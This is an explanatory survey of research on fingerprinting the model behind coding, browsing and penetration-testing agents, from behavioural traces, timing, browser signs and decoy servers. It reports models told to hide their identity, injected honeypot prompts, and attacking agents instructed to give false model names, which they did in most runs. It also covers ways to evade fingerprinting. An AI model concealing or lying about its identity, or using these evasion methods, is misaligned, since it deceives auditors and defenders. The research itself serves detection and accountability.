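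Models probably imitate documents to some extent, because they imitate text written by people as well as by other models. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), 16 versions of Gemma and Llama continued conversations that people had written. On sentence-level features such as length and the use of pronouns and articles, their replies matched the previous speaker's message more closely than randomly chosen lines did, and in many cases more closely than the original human replies had. Models tuned to follow instructions generally imitated less, but they repeated more names from the previous message than people did. The study tested only dialogue, and a model may treat a help page or a database record differently.

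LINEUP's protection against false positives should still hold when the context includes documents, because it requires the suspect and the references to have the same context and settings, whatever that context contains. It may well catch fewer substitutes, though, because replies that closely follow a document contain less of the model's own writing to compare. Modarres and colleagues' results for combined notes suggest that this loss could be large.

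An auditor who wants to try this on an agent needs the exact context that produced each reply. The developer of the kettle shop's assistant can get it from the harness logs, but Maria can't. The auditor should replay the recorded search results and order data, since a fresh search might return different text. They should also record any tool calls in the reference replies without running them, since running the calls from four references could issue four extra refunds.

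A relay may add material that the auditor can't see. Tian tested harmless changes to an honest local model, including a new temperature and a system prompt that was missing from the references. LINEUP rejected between 0% and 14% of these conversations when it used the writing classifier. When it scored each reply by its likelihood under the claimed model, a temperature change alone led to rejection every time. The writing classifier is the better choice if the auditor only wants to know which model is running.

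If the auditor can't collect new references, they can at least remove copied text before classifying a reply. Tian's 8-gram masking is the only example among these studies, and it was used to rule out an explanation, not to improve accuracy. Masking exact matches is easy for anyone who has the context, but it misses passages the model has reworded. *LAQuer* (2025) describes a way to find those by giving GPT-4o a sentence from the output and the source texts, and instructing it to copy out the source passages that support the sentence. The method is meant to help readers check facts, and using it to clean text for a classifier is untested.

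Anyone who masks copied passages should do so in the reference replies too, so that the classifier doesn't treat the gaps as a feature of the suspect model. Replacing each passage with a neutral marker is probably better than deleting it, because the marker preserves where and how often the model quoted. Sun and colleagues' results suggest leaving phrases such as "according to the text" in place.

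Short replies may have too little text left to classify after masking. Maria's reply has about twenty words without the copied policy sentence, the order details, the signature and the footer. Modarres and colleagues paraphrased text and stripped its formatting, then tried to identify which of eight models had written it. With 50 words, they were right only 22% to 27% of the time. Masked replies differ from paraphrased ones, but an observer with short replies should still pool many from the same agent before naming a model.

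## Identifying the model behind a coding agent from how it works

Someone who runs a coding agent on their own machine can record both how the agent works and its final message. Suppose a programmer at the kettle shop asks an agent running on a model bought through the relay to fix a bug in the refund code. The harness log shows which files the agent opened, whether it ran the tests before or after its edit, and what it did when a test failed. These choices remain visible even when the final message is too short to classify or is mostly copied text.

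Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, a different group from the one behind AgentProv, had three models fix the same small bug using the same harness. All three wrote an equivalent one-line fix, so an auditor with only the patches would have had almost no evidence of which model wrote each one. But the models took 5, 8 and 14 steps and differed in how much they inspected, tested and reviewed.

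### What the log records

A good log also separates the model's decisions from everything else in the context. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes how the open-source harness OpenHands stores tool calls, tool results, harness errors, system prompts and messages as different types of event. An auditor can therefore drop the tool results and keep the sequence of calls, without guessing where each piece of text came from.

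Two features of OpenHands can still mislead an auditor. When the history gets too long, the harness sends the model a summary in place of older events, although the full log keeps them. Developers can also send different requests to different models, for example images to one and plain text to another, so a single trajectory may contain output from several models.

Tool results still influence an agent's decisions even when the auditor separates the two, since almost any model acts differently after a failed test than after a passed one. To compare models fairly, the auditor has to give them the same repository, tests and failures.

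Models that score equally well under matched conditions can still work quite differently. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 models in one harness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. Opus spent most of the later part of its runs on the project's existing tests, whereas Gemini relied on tests it wrote itself and turned to the existing ones only at the end. Gemini also backtracked more, moving away from a known correct fix after getting close to it. On a harder benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.7 scored equally, but GPT-5.6-Sol typically got halfway to a correct fix 41% of the way through a run, compared with 69% for Grok.

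These are averages over many runs, and Gupta and colleagues didn't try to name a model from a single run. They also adapted the harness slightly to each model family. The prompt for Claude models set a target number of tool calls, while the one for Gemini and Grok just encouraged them to use tools as much as possible. Some of the difference between Opus and Gemini may come from those prompts. Both models also spent more of their effort on editing when the repairs were larger, so a reference collected on one kind of task may not fit another.

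### Three pairs of repair tasks

LIDAR, Wang and colleagues' method, deals with this by giving every model the same three short tasks. Each task has two versions that ask for the same final result but differ in one condition.

| Pair | Task | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | The prompt doesn't mention testing | The prompt requires the agent to run the tests and report the result |
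| Recover | Run the tests, fix a function that checks for even numbers, and confirm that the tests pass | The tests run normally | The first test run returns a temporary error marked as safe to retry |
| Resolve | Trim usernames, make them lowercase and reject empty ones, without changing the tests | The tests agree with the specification | One test requires the original capitals |

An agent can solve each task correctly in several reasonable ways. In version B of the recovery task, one model might rerun the tests immediately, while another might first read the test script to find out what went wrong. The resolve prompt tells the agent to follow the specification if a test contradicts it, and the auditor checks whether the agent did so and whether it altered the test.

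Pairing the versions helps separate a model's habits from the difficulty of the task. LIDAR keeps the behaviour from both versions instead of just the difference between them. With only the difference, a model that always tests its work would look the same as one that never does, because neither changes its behaviour between versions.

The agent works on a fresh copy of the repository in each run. Six runs, one for each version of each task, make up one sample, and LIDAR returns one verdict per sample. A separate check confirms that version B produced the intended condition, such as the temporary error.

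### From log entries to a score

Harnesses record the same action in different formats and often under different tool names. A classifier that read the raw names could recognise the harness instead of the model, so Wang and colleagues wrote an adapter for each harness that translates its events into shared types. These include reading or inspecting, changing a file, running a command successfully, running a command that fails, and sending a message. LIDAR ignores raw file paths, response times and anything the model says about its own identity.

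LIDAR then turns the six translated trajectories into a list of numbers, called features, that describe, for example, how often the agent tests, what it tends to do after reading a file, how often it repeats or reverses its work, and whether it checks its last edit. The current version, from November 2026, uses 272 features. The first version, from September, used 958, of which 756 described behaviour in a particular task version and 202 gave the average and spread of 101 measures across the six runs.

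The current version compares a sample with a Gaussian reference model, which describes a known model's usual behaviour by bell curves. A sample scores well if its features are close to that model's averages, relative to how much they normally vary. For a single feature with value x, the log-likelihood under a Gaussian is

ln p(x) = −(x − μ)²/(2σ²) − ln σ − ½ ln 2π,

where μ is the known model's average and σ its standard deviation.

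Suppose one candidate reads four files on average before its first edit and another reads seven, both with a standard deviation of one. If the suspect agent reads five, the squared term is −0.5 for the first candidate and −2 for the second. The difference of 1.5 favours the first candidate by about 4.5 to 1. An auditor shouldn't multiply such ratios across hundreds of features as if the features were independent, because many of them measure overlapping habits. An agent that tests often also tends to have more failed tests and more edits after failures. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking candidates than as literal odds.

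The first version of LIDAR sorted each feature into a few categories and counted how often a known model's reference samples fell into each category. With that larger set of features, counting was more accurate than five other classifiers, including a simple Gaussian one. The current version uses a Gaussian model instead, which suggests that the best scoring rule depends on the features and the amount of reference data.

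### How often LIDAR names the right model

Wang and colleagues tested the current version on 24 models in three harnesses. Top-1 accuracy was 91.4%, 98.9% and 96.3%, compared with about 4% for guessing. MET, the character-by-character comparison, was the best text-based method, with 77.1%, 81.3% and 66.7%. LLMmap was right between 45% and 57% of the time.

The first version covered more models (36 from seven families) in two harnesses: OpenCode, a full interactive coding tool, and mini-swe-agent, a much simpler loop. The table also includes Bruckner's one-word-answer method and ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's replies change when the auditor rewords a question.

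| Method | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|
| LIDAR, first version | 88.4% | 95.1% |
| MET | 86.7% | 59.2% |
| One-word answers | 73.3% | 27.2% |
| LLMmap | 61.4% | 56.3% |
| ZeroPrint | 28.3% | 40.0% |

LIDAR's lead over MET was less than two percentage points in OpenCode, well within the variation between repeated trials of MET, but 36 points in mini-swe-agent. LIDAR's accuracy varied less between the two harnesses than MET's did. So text-based methods can do nearly as well as LIDAR in some harnesses, but the auditor can't tell in advance which ones.

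The comparison probably understates how well the other methods can work. MET tests whether two samples match and wasn't designed to pick one of 36 names. The one-word method had five answers to each of eight questions, far fewer than Bruckner collected. These results therefore don't show that short questions fail inside coding agents, where Yan and colleagues' multiple-choice questions worked well.

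LIDAR's runs are also longer than those of MET and LLMmap, because each one is a whole repair task with a call to the model at every step. For each model and harness in the 36-model test, Wang and colleagues collected six reference samples and six test samples, or 72 runs in all. MET used 100 runs and LLMmap 320, but most of those needed only a short answer.

All these accuracy figures are for a closed set, so they give little evidence of how well LIDAR would recognise an unlisted model. The first version of LIDAR described an open-set extension without testing it. Each known model would have its own minimum score, and a second threshold on the gap between the two best matches could reject ambiguous cases. The auditor would have to set these thresholds using separate samples from listed and unlisted models. The current version adds the undecided verdict.

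### Which behaviour matters most

To see what LIDAR depends on, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the first version and repeated the 36-model test, pooling the results from both harnesses.

| What LIDAR used | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 93.5% |
| Averages and spreads across the six runs only | 89.8% |
| Details of each task version only | 75.0% |
| Everything except the verify pair | 88.2% |
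| Everything except the recover pair | 88.4% |
| Everything except the resolve pair | 85.2% |
| Version A of each task only | 84.3% |
| Version B of each task only | 85.9% |

Most of the performance came from the 202 averages and spreads, and the 756 detailed features added less than four points. With only six reference samples per model, the detailed features are probably too noisy to be much use on their own.

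The loss from using one version of each task is weaker evidence for the paired design than it seems, because removing version B also halves the number of runs, and any method gets worse with half the data. A fairer comparison would run version A twice, to keep the total at six runs, but the study doesn't include one. Dropping a pair also reduces the number of runs, so those results have the same problem, although the larger loss without the resolve tasks suggests that a contradictory test is a particularly good probe.

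Features describing how the agent ordered, repeated and revisited its work supplied a little over half of the evidence in mini-swe-agent and about 70% in OpenCode. In a typical correct identification, the ten most informative kinds of behaviour supplied about a third of the evidence, and reaching 80% took more than forty. An imitator would therefore have many behaviours to copy, but an auditor would have no single telltale action to show a provider who disputes the verdict.

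### Instructions to hide the model's identity

A relay could tell the model to conceal its name, or could edit the model's replies on the way back. Wang and colleagues tried both on six closely related models from the GLM and Qwen families, keeping the references unchanged. They instructed the models to avoid or alter statements about their identity, and they edited the replies by removing model names, adding a notice at the start and changing the spacing.

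| Harness and method | No interference | Told to hide its identity | Replies edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, LIDAR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenCode, MET | 83.3% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| OpenCode, LLMmap | 16.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| mini-swe-agent, LIDAR | 97.2% | 91.7% | 97.2% |
| mini-swe-agent, MET | 50.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| mini-swe-agent, LLMmap | 56.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The test was small. LIDAR's drop from 97.2% to 91.7% is equivalent to two extra errors in 36 samples, and the MET figures are all multiples of one sixth, so they may be based on one decision per model. In the first version of the study, the identity instruction lowered LIDAR's score more, by 8 points in OpenCode and 11 in mini-swe-agent.

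LIDAR was almost certain to withstand the edited replies, because the editing left the tool calls and the repository untouched. The identity instruction is a better test, but it doesn't tell the model to work differently. A hidden instruction to "always run the tests before finishing" would change behaviour that LIDAR measures directly. Version B of the verify task contains nearly that instruction, which LIDAR uses because it can change how an agent works. An honest relay that added its own coding rules might therefore fail the check. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, so an auditor who gets a mismatch should ask about hidden instructions, as with AgentProv's comparison of tool choices.

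### How a model repairs a failed tool call

Unlike LIDAR's recovery task, which uses an artificial error, *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gets the model to make its own mistake and observes how the model repairs it. It asks the agent to pass an awkward string to a tool and preserve every character, for example an order number with an invisible Unicode character in the middle. GPT-4o usually copies this string correctly. The Llama 3 models often insert a line break after the invisible character, which makes the tool call invalid JSON, the format the tool expects. The harness rejects the call and returns an error, and the model tries again.

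The initial error depends partly on the model's tokenizer. Zhao and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.54) between how differently models split the string and how differently they fail. This helps to separate model families but not models that share a tokenizer, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, which fail in the same way at first but repair the error differently. The 8B model often cuts the string short, which causes a second error, and it can get stuck repeating this. The 70B model more often escapes the character, writing it in a coded form that JSON allows.

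AgentTrace treats the repairs as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before it. It estimates those probabilities from known models, with a separate set for each type of initial error. Suppose that, after a certain error, candidate A shortens the string 50% of the time and, having done so, shortens it again 60% of the time. For candidate B, the figures are 20% and 10%. The probability of shortening twice is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for A and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for B, so that sequence favours A by 15 to 1. For each string, AgentTrace divides the logarithm of the sequence's probability by the number of repairs, so that one long series of retries doesn't decide the result. It then adds up these values over many strings.

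Zhao and colleagues tested six models in one LangChain harness with a strict parser. They instructed the five open models to claim to be GPT-4o. Given 50 strings held out from the references, AgentTrace identified the right model 96.0% of the time, compared with 29.6% for a classifier based on writing style. AgentTrace's accuracy was 92.8% with ten strings and 65.2% with one. Accuracy stayed above 94% under three system prompts, including one that required bare JSON.

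| Evidence used | Llama 3 pair | Qwen 2.5 pair | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error only | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.8% |
| First error and ordered repairs | 93.0% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The first row is consistent with the first error always identifying the model's family but never its size. GPT-4o and Mistral would then be identified correctly every time and the other four models half the time, for an average of 67%. If so, nearly all the improvement in the second row comes from distinguishing the large models from the small ones.

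Zhao and colleagues also counted the types of repair without regard to their order, which gave 77.0%. They take the difference from 96.0% as evidence that the order matters. It probably does, but the count also seems to have left out the first error. Counting repairs identified Mistral only 78% of the time, although the first error alone must have identified it almost always, so the 19-point gap apparently overstates what the order adds.

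These results may not hold for current agents. The candidates were GPT-4o and open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B generation, and newer models may copy awkward strings without error. Zhao and colleagues also found their test strings with a search that used the same six models and favoured strings that only GPT-4o copied correctly, so an auditor checking a different claimed model would have to repeat the search. The method also needs a harness that passes errors back to the model and allows retries. Many of the failures disappear if the harness strips invisible characters or encodes the tool call for the model. LIDAR's artificial error is less sensitive to these details because it makes the first test run fail for every model.

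### How much of the behaviour belongs to the harness

LIDAR and AgentTrace compare a suspect with references from the same harness. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate reference for each model in each harness and didn't test LIDAR on a harness missing from the references. Translating the log entries into shared types gives "ran a test" the same meaning in every harness, but a model can still run tests more often in one harness than in another.

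*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) measured how far behaviour shifts when the harness changes. It used public records of ten agents working on repair tasks in four harnesses. It reduced each trajectory to a sequence of actions, such as searching, reading a file, editing and running a test, and merged actions that often occur together into longer units. It compared agents by Jensen–Shannon divergence, the 0-to-1 measure that Bruckner used for one-word answers.

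| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| A model and a smaller one trained on its trajectories | 0.250 |
| Different generations of one model family | 0.518 |
| The same model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

Changing the harness altered behaviour about as much as switching model generations. But only one model in the study, Claude 3.5, ran in two harnesses, so the 0.533 comes from a single pair. One of those harnesses, Agentless, puts the model through a fixed 13-step procedure, however hard the task. Two harnesses that both let the model choose its next action might differ much less.

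Oderinwale also trained a classifier that matched unseen trajectories to the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. That accuracy doesn't show how well the classifier identifies models, because Agentless, Moatless and DARS each ran with only one model, so recognising the harness was enough to name those agents. Agents that shared a harness were harder to tell apart, and two of them, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had F1 scores of only 0.20 to 0.30. (F1 combines the share of an agent's runs that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses of that agent that are right.) Scores that low are hard to reconcile with 85.7% overall unless they come from a different test. Accuracy barely changed on tasks the classifier hadn't seen, which is good evidence that it wasn't memorising tasks.

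Separating the model's influence from the harness's requires holding one of them constant. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of coding harnesses and suggests experiments that keep the model fixed and change one harness feature at a time, such as the loop that controls when the model is called. These features vary widely. SWE-agent gives the model 35 tools, while Aider gives it none and leaves the user in charge of the process.

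Vats and Golev (2026) come close to such an experiment in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on the same 50 tasks in three harnesses, with largely identical system prompts. The agents took about two turns per task without editing a file or issuing a new command in OpenCode, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in Goose. That is a tenfold difference between harnesses, whereas the two models differed by less than 10%. An auditor who compared an agent in OpenCode with a reference from Goose could easily mistake the change of harness for a change of model.

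Vats and Golev conclude that the way an agent fails also depends on the harness and is largely independent of the model. Their counts support this for OpenHands, the only harness in which agents submitted plausible but wrong solutions, six times with Qwen and eight with MiniMax. Goose and OpenCode differed less from each other. The most common failure in both was a breakdown in reasoning, with 15 to 20 cases per model in Goose and 15 or 16 in OpenCode. The models also differed within a harness. In Goose, MiniMax ran out of turns eight times and Qwen only once. This failure couldn't occur in OpenCode, which had no turn limit in these tests. An auditor can therefore learn something about the model from how an agent fails, but only by comparing runs from the same harness with the same limits.

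A classifier can also identify the product very accurately without identifying the model. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from five coding products. Its classifier identified the product with an F1 score of 97.2%. The features included commit message format and description length, which a product's instructions and templates can shape. A match with Cursor, for example, doesn't reveal which of several models the user had selected.

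The programmer at the kettle shop knows which harness is running and can collect reference runs in it, with the same version, tools and limits. Wang and colleagues used 36 reference runs per model in the 36-model test. At that rate, adding another harness for all 36 models would take 1,296 runs, so the programmer has good reason to start with a short list of likely substitutes. Reusing references from a different harness would save runs but would be risky, because Lugoloobi and colleagues' browsing classifier fell to near chance in an unfamiliar harness.

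Even matched references may not reveal a substitute that learned to work like the claimed model. The smaller model in Oderinwale's comparison, SWE-agent-LM-32B, was trained on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two were more similar than any other pair in the study. Questions about obscure facts might distinguish such a pair better, because a small model trained to copy how another model works doesn't necessarily acquire its knowledge.

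## Identifying the model from outside the agent

The programmer in the coding example knew which harness was running and could collect references in it, but a website owner usually can't. When a shopping agent visits the kettle shop's website, the shop can try to identify the model from the agent's actions on the page alone, or it can build something into the site that the agent has to respond to.

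### Naming a browsing model from its clicks and pauses

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested the passive approach on 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and nine open models that they ran themselves. Each model attempted to answer 600 questions using Wikipedia and complete 450 shopping requests on Amazon, all drawn from four existing benchmarks. All the models used the same harness, Midscene.js, which sends screenshots to the model and carries out its clicks and typing. A script in each page recorded every click, scroll, key press and page change, with times to the nearest millisecond. The researchers added this script through their test browser, but a site owner could add a similar one to their own pages.

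Each session was reduced to 41 features. Some describe timing, such as the average gap between clicks and the time before the first action. Others describe the actions, such as how far down the page the agent scrolls, how widely its clicks are spread, and what share of its key presses are keys like Enter and Tab. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, then used these features to pick one of the 14 names.

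The study's headline F1 score of up to 96% is for its most recognisable model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average over all 14 models was 79% on that set and 73% to 75% on the other three, compared with about 7% for guessing. The lowest score was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping sets. The average rose to about 97% when there were only two models to choose from instead of 14.

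The classifier needs a fairly long visit, so a shop can learn little about the model behind an agent that opens one product page and leaves. The classifier's average F1 was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after fifty and 72% after a hundred, close to the 75% it reached with complete sessions.

### What random delays do

Timing features contributed most to these identifications, so adding random pauses between actions is an obvious defence. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that such pauses sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary sessions. Retraining the classifier on sessions with similar delays restored most of the lost accuracy.

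An invented example shows why retraining helps. Suppose model A's clicks alternate between gaps of 4 and 5 seconds, while model B's alternate between 2 and 7. Both average 4.5 seconds, but the standard deviation is 0.5 seconds for A and 2.5 for B. Adding a random delay of up to 5 seconds before each click raises those figures to about 1.53 and 2.89. A's new figure is slightly closer to B's old one than to its own, so the original classifier makes mistakes. But the two models still differ from each other, and a classifier retrained on delayed sessions can use that difference. In the real experiment, the retrained classifier also relied more on where the agent clicked and which keys it used.

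Standard instructions had a similar effect. In a test with four models, the researchers told each one to make a single short search, inspect the results in order, avoid revisiting pages and stop after choosing a product. The F1 score of a classifier trained on the original prompt fell from 92% to 44%. Retraining on sessions with the new prompt raised it to 96%, so the models still behaved differently from one another under the new instructions. A site owner rarely knows a visiting agent's instructions, but a classifier trained on both prompts scored 89% on the original and 91% on the new one.

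Timing is another problem because an agent's speed depends partly on the computers and software that run its model. The researchers tested the effect of software by running three open models on two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. A classifier trained on one program and tested on the other scored 83% to 84%, compared with 94% to 97% when it had trained on both. With all timing features removed, it still scored 70% to 73%, about twice the rate for guessing among three models. The serving program therefore accounts for only part of the fingerprint. The researchers didn't vary the hardware or its location, and a relay between the agent and the model could add further delays.

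A result in the study's appendix is another reason for caution. The classifier's scores for Qwen3.5-27B on the two sets of Wikipedia questions were 91% and 97% when it had trained on the same set, but below 2% when it had trained on the other. If the fingerprint belongs mainly to the model, switching between two kinds of question on the same website shouldn't make the model almost unrecognisable. Something else, such as server load, may have changed between the two collections.

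### New tasks, websites and harnesses

Other models also became harder to recognise when the task changed, though usually not by as much. The table gives the average F1 when the classifier was trained and tested under different conditions.

| Training sessions | Candidates | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same set of tasks | 14 | 73–79% |
| Other set of tasks on the same website | 14 | 41–56% |
| Both sets of tasks on the same website | 14 | 71–81% |
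| Other website | 14 | 26–30% |
| Same harness | 6 | 80–83% |
| Other harness | 6 | 10–21% |
| Both harnesses | 6 | 74–81% |

For the kettle shop, the results for tasks and websites are encouraging. It only needs to recognise agents on its own site, and it can collect reference sessions there by sending known models to do things such as browse for kettles or ask about returns. Retraining with 14 candidate models took about three seconds, although the API charges for collecting all the sessions came to $2,890.

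The harness is a harder problem because the visitor chooses it. The second harness tested was Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as a screenshot. Training on both harnesses recovered most of the accuracy lost by switching between them, but this does not show that the same would hold for a third, and the shop may not know which harnesses its visitors use.

### Recognising a model that isn't on the list

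New models will also visit the shop before it has references for them. To test this case, Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time, trained the classifier on the other 13, and measured how well it could separate the missing model's sessions from theirs. They report the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Most models scored above 0.6. The best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions. A score of 0.84 is useful for deciding which visits to examine but too weak to support a conclusion about a single visitor. Seed-2.0-Lite scored 0.38 on one of the shopping sets, so its sessions tended to look more familiar than those of models the classifier had trained on.

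Seed is easy to name but hard to recognise as new, probably because the classifier can learn the combination of features that separates Seed from the other 13 models only when Seed is on the list. When Seed is missing, the classifier learns only what separates those 13 from one another, and on those features Seed may look like a typical example of one of them.

### Signs of the browser and the connection

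The shop can learn something about the harness before the agent clicks anything. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, which differs between programs. This list serves as a TLS fingerprint, named after the protocol that secures web traffic. Once the page has loaded, a script can also read the browser's version, screen size, number of processor cores and other settings.

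In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) used such signs to identify six web agents, ordinary browsers and automation tools over about 1,400 visits to test sites. A classifier identified the right tool 45% of the time from TLS fingerprints and 93% of the time from browser settings. Adding the network address raised accuracy to 99%. ChatGPT Agent was the only tool with a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels, and it reported 13 processor cores. Skyvern was the only one that used Microsoft Edge.

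These signs identify the tool and reveal little about the model. Fayolle and colleagues ran several of the tools with more than one model and found that the choice of model had no significant effect on the TLS fingerprint. This makes sense because the browser, not the model, opens the connection. The 99% figure also reflects favourable conditions, since the training and test visits came from the same machines and the same few weeks. A local agent on someone else's laptop would report that laptop's screen and processor.

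Attempts to hide these signs often made the tools easier to detect. Crawl4AI's stealth mode, for example, gave "default" as its permission setting for notifications, a value that real browsers don't use. Browser Use's stealth mode connected from data-centre addresses with poor reputations, while its normal cloud service used addresses that looked like home connections.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much the harness contributes. The researchers ran three open-source agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. They also ran the agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell with their own models. Each agent visited seven test pages thirty times. A classifier using mouse movements, key presses and other actions on the page identified all six agents and a group of human visitors without error.

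The three open-source agents all used the same model, so the classifier must have told them apart by something else. The harness explains some of the differences. Skyvern puts text straight into a form field, so the page records no key presses, whereas the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agents typed one character at a time and produced 40 to 70 key presses. An observer who attributed the lack of key presses to the model would fail to recognize that model in a harness that types.

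The three commercial agents had nearly identical network fingerprints but differed in how they moved the mouse and typed. Kang and colleagues suggest that the agents share infrastructure, though running them in the same kind of test browser could also produce matching fingerprints. The differences in behavior might come from the models or from each agent's own software for turning the model's decisions into clicks, and the experiment can't separate the two. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) similarly found, in a study of seven browsing agents, that browser settings did little to separate agents that shared a browser, while typing, scrolling and mouse movements did.

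The shop could combine the two kinds of evidence. Connection and browser signs are available almost immediately, and Kang and colleagues' classifier passed 60% F1 after three page requests. The shop could use these signs to choose the harness, then identify the model with a classifier trained in that harness. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and a mistake in the first step would probably ruin the second. When the product is tied to one developer, as ChatGPT Agent is, the first step alone narrows the list of possible models considerably.

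A network observer who does not control the website can learn even less about the model. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows that patterns in the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent can reveal which agent application is in use. This again identifies the application, but not necessarily the model inside it.

### Commands typed by an attacking agent

An agent that breaks into a server may never load a web page, but it does run commands. *Trace*, a 2026 study by Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay, uses the shell commands run on a decoy server to identify the model behind a penetration-testing agent, which attacks a system to find security holes. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues report that *Trace* identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions.

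They also point out that the test was narrow. *Trace* used seven models, each from a different family, in one scenario resembling a hacking exercise, and the training and test sessions came from the same conditions. The 98% figure therefore doesn't show whether commands can distinguish two models from the same family, or whether the method works when the attacker has a different goal. An agent looking for passwords would run different commands from one trying to stay hidden, even with the same model. *Trace* didn't try to identify the harness.

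### Making the agent state its model

The owner of a decoy server can test visitors as well as watch them. An early attempt, *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), placed prompt injections in the server's welcome banner and in the output of common commands. Some of these told the visitor to do something a human or an ordinary program wouldn't do, and the researchers used the responses together with timing to detect AI agents.

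Current models recognise injected requests for their model name. Pasquini and colleagues put a standard injection on a decoy server to make attacking agents report which model they ran on. In 30 runs, no agent gave its own model name. The agents identified the text as an injection during the attack, and many then concluded that the server was a trap.

Their own system, Shibboleth, asks for the model's name as part of a service the agent tries to use. One decoy offers deployment keys through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. To open a session, the agent must fill in a field naming the model it runs on. The real protocol has a related optional field, so the request looks plausible. With this version, the agent gave its true model name in 14 of 15 runs.

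A single answer isn't reliable, however, because agents often try other names. In the main experiment, the agent gave a name more than once in 80% of runs and gave at least one false name in 32%. The false names were mostly retired models, such as GPT-4o, or placeholders. Claude-Sonnet-5 sent the names of six older models, then a correct name, then an older model's name again.

Shibboleth therefore takes the first valid name. A name is valid if it has the right format, refers to a language model and isn't on a list of common false answers. This rule identified the model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first answer. However, it would reject a truthful answer from an agent running on one of the retired models.

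An agent can name a model that the defender has never tested, which is an advantage over every reference-based method. In a small deployment on the internet, an attacking agent gave its model as DeepSeek-V4.1 and its harness as DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the experiment. Nobody outside the attacker's side can confirm the answer.

### Reading the text when there is no usable name

If the agent doesn't give a valid name, Shibboleth uses the agent's writing to identify the model. After the agent opens a session, the MCP decoy requests a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change before it releases the keys. It rejects very short answers. A second decoy, which uses the agent communication protocol A2A, imitates a company desk for approving changes and requests several similar documents.

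The classifier breaks each piece of writing into runs of two to five characters and counts them, giving more weight to runs that few texts contain. This turns the text into a long list of numbers. The average over all the agent's texts, f, is its fingerprint. As in LLMmap, each known model m has a template, Tₘ, here the average fingerprint of its reference runs. The classifier picks the model with the highest value of

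cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ),

where μ is the average fingerprint of all the reference runs. Subtracting μ removes what all the models have in common, such as the vocabulary of deployment notes. The cosine is 1 when the two remainders point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them in three harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Claude-Opus-5 ran only in Claude Code. Each attack had one of seven goals, such as collecting passwords or getting in without attracting attention. To check whether the reference templates would work in new conditions, they built them with one goal or one harness left out at a time.

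| Decoy and evidence | Familiar conditions | New goal | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, stated name | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| MCP, text only | 45% | 36% | 41% |
| MCP, combined | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| A2A, stated name | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A2A, text only | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| A2A, combined | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The combined method's accuracy of 90% to 92% comes almost entirely from agents that state their own model, and the text adds only two or three percentage points. Text alone is 36% to 54% accurate, far better than guessing among 15 models (about 7%), but it is usually useful only for narrowing the candidates. The right model was among the top three in 54% to 78% of runs. Accuracy also varied widely between models, from 21% for GLM-5.3 to 81% for Grok-4.6 in familiar conditions.

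Switching to an unfamiliar harness lowered accuracy on text by only three or four points, whereas it reduced Lugoloobi and colleagues' click-based classifier to guessing. Yan and colleagues' multiple-choice questions also worked across harnesses. A website owner who can require a written answer or a choice should therefore use one of these before relying on clicks.

The text results may still be somewhat optimistic. Pasquini and colleagues used Claude-Opus-5 to design the decoys and improve them over repeated simulated attacks, which used the five models that were hardest to identify of the same 15. They held out goals and harnesses but never a whole model, so models that played no part in the design could be harder to tell apart.

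### When the operator tells the agent to lie

An attacker who knows about these decoys can instruct the agent to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues tried this with six models on the A2A decoy by instructing each model to hide its identity and give one of three other names whenever asked.

| Evidence | No instruction | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Stated name | 95% | 8% |
| Text only | 81% | 77% |

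The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8%, because it accepts any valid name and uses the text only when there isn't one. The text barely changed, which is good evidence that giving a false name doesn't alter how a model writes.

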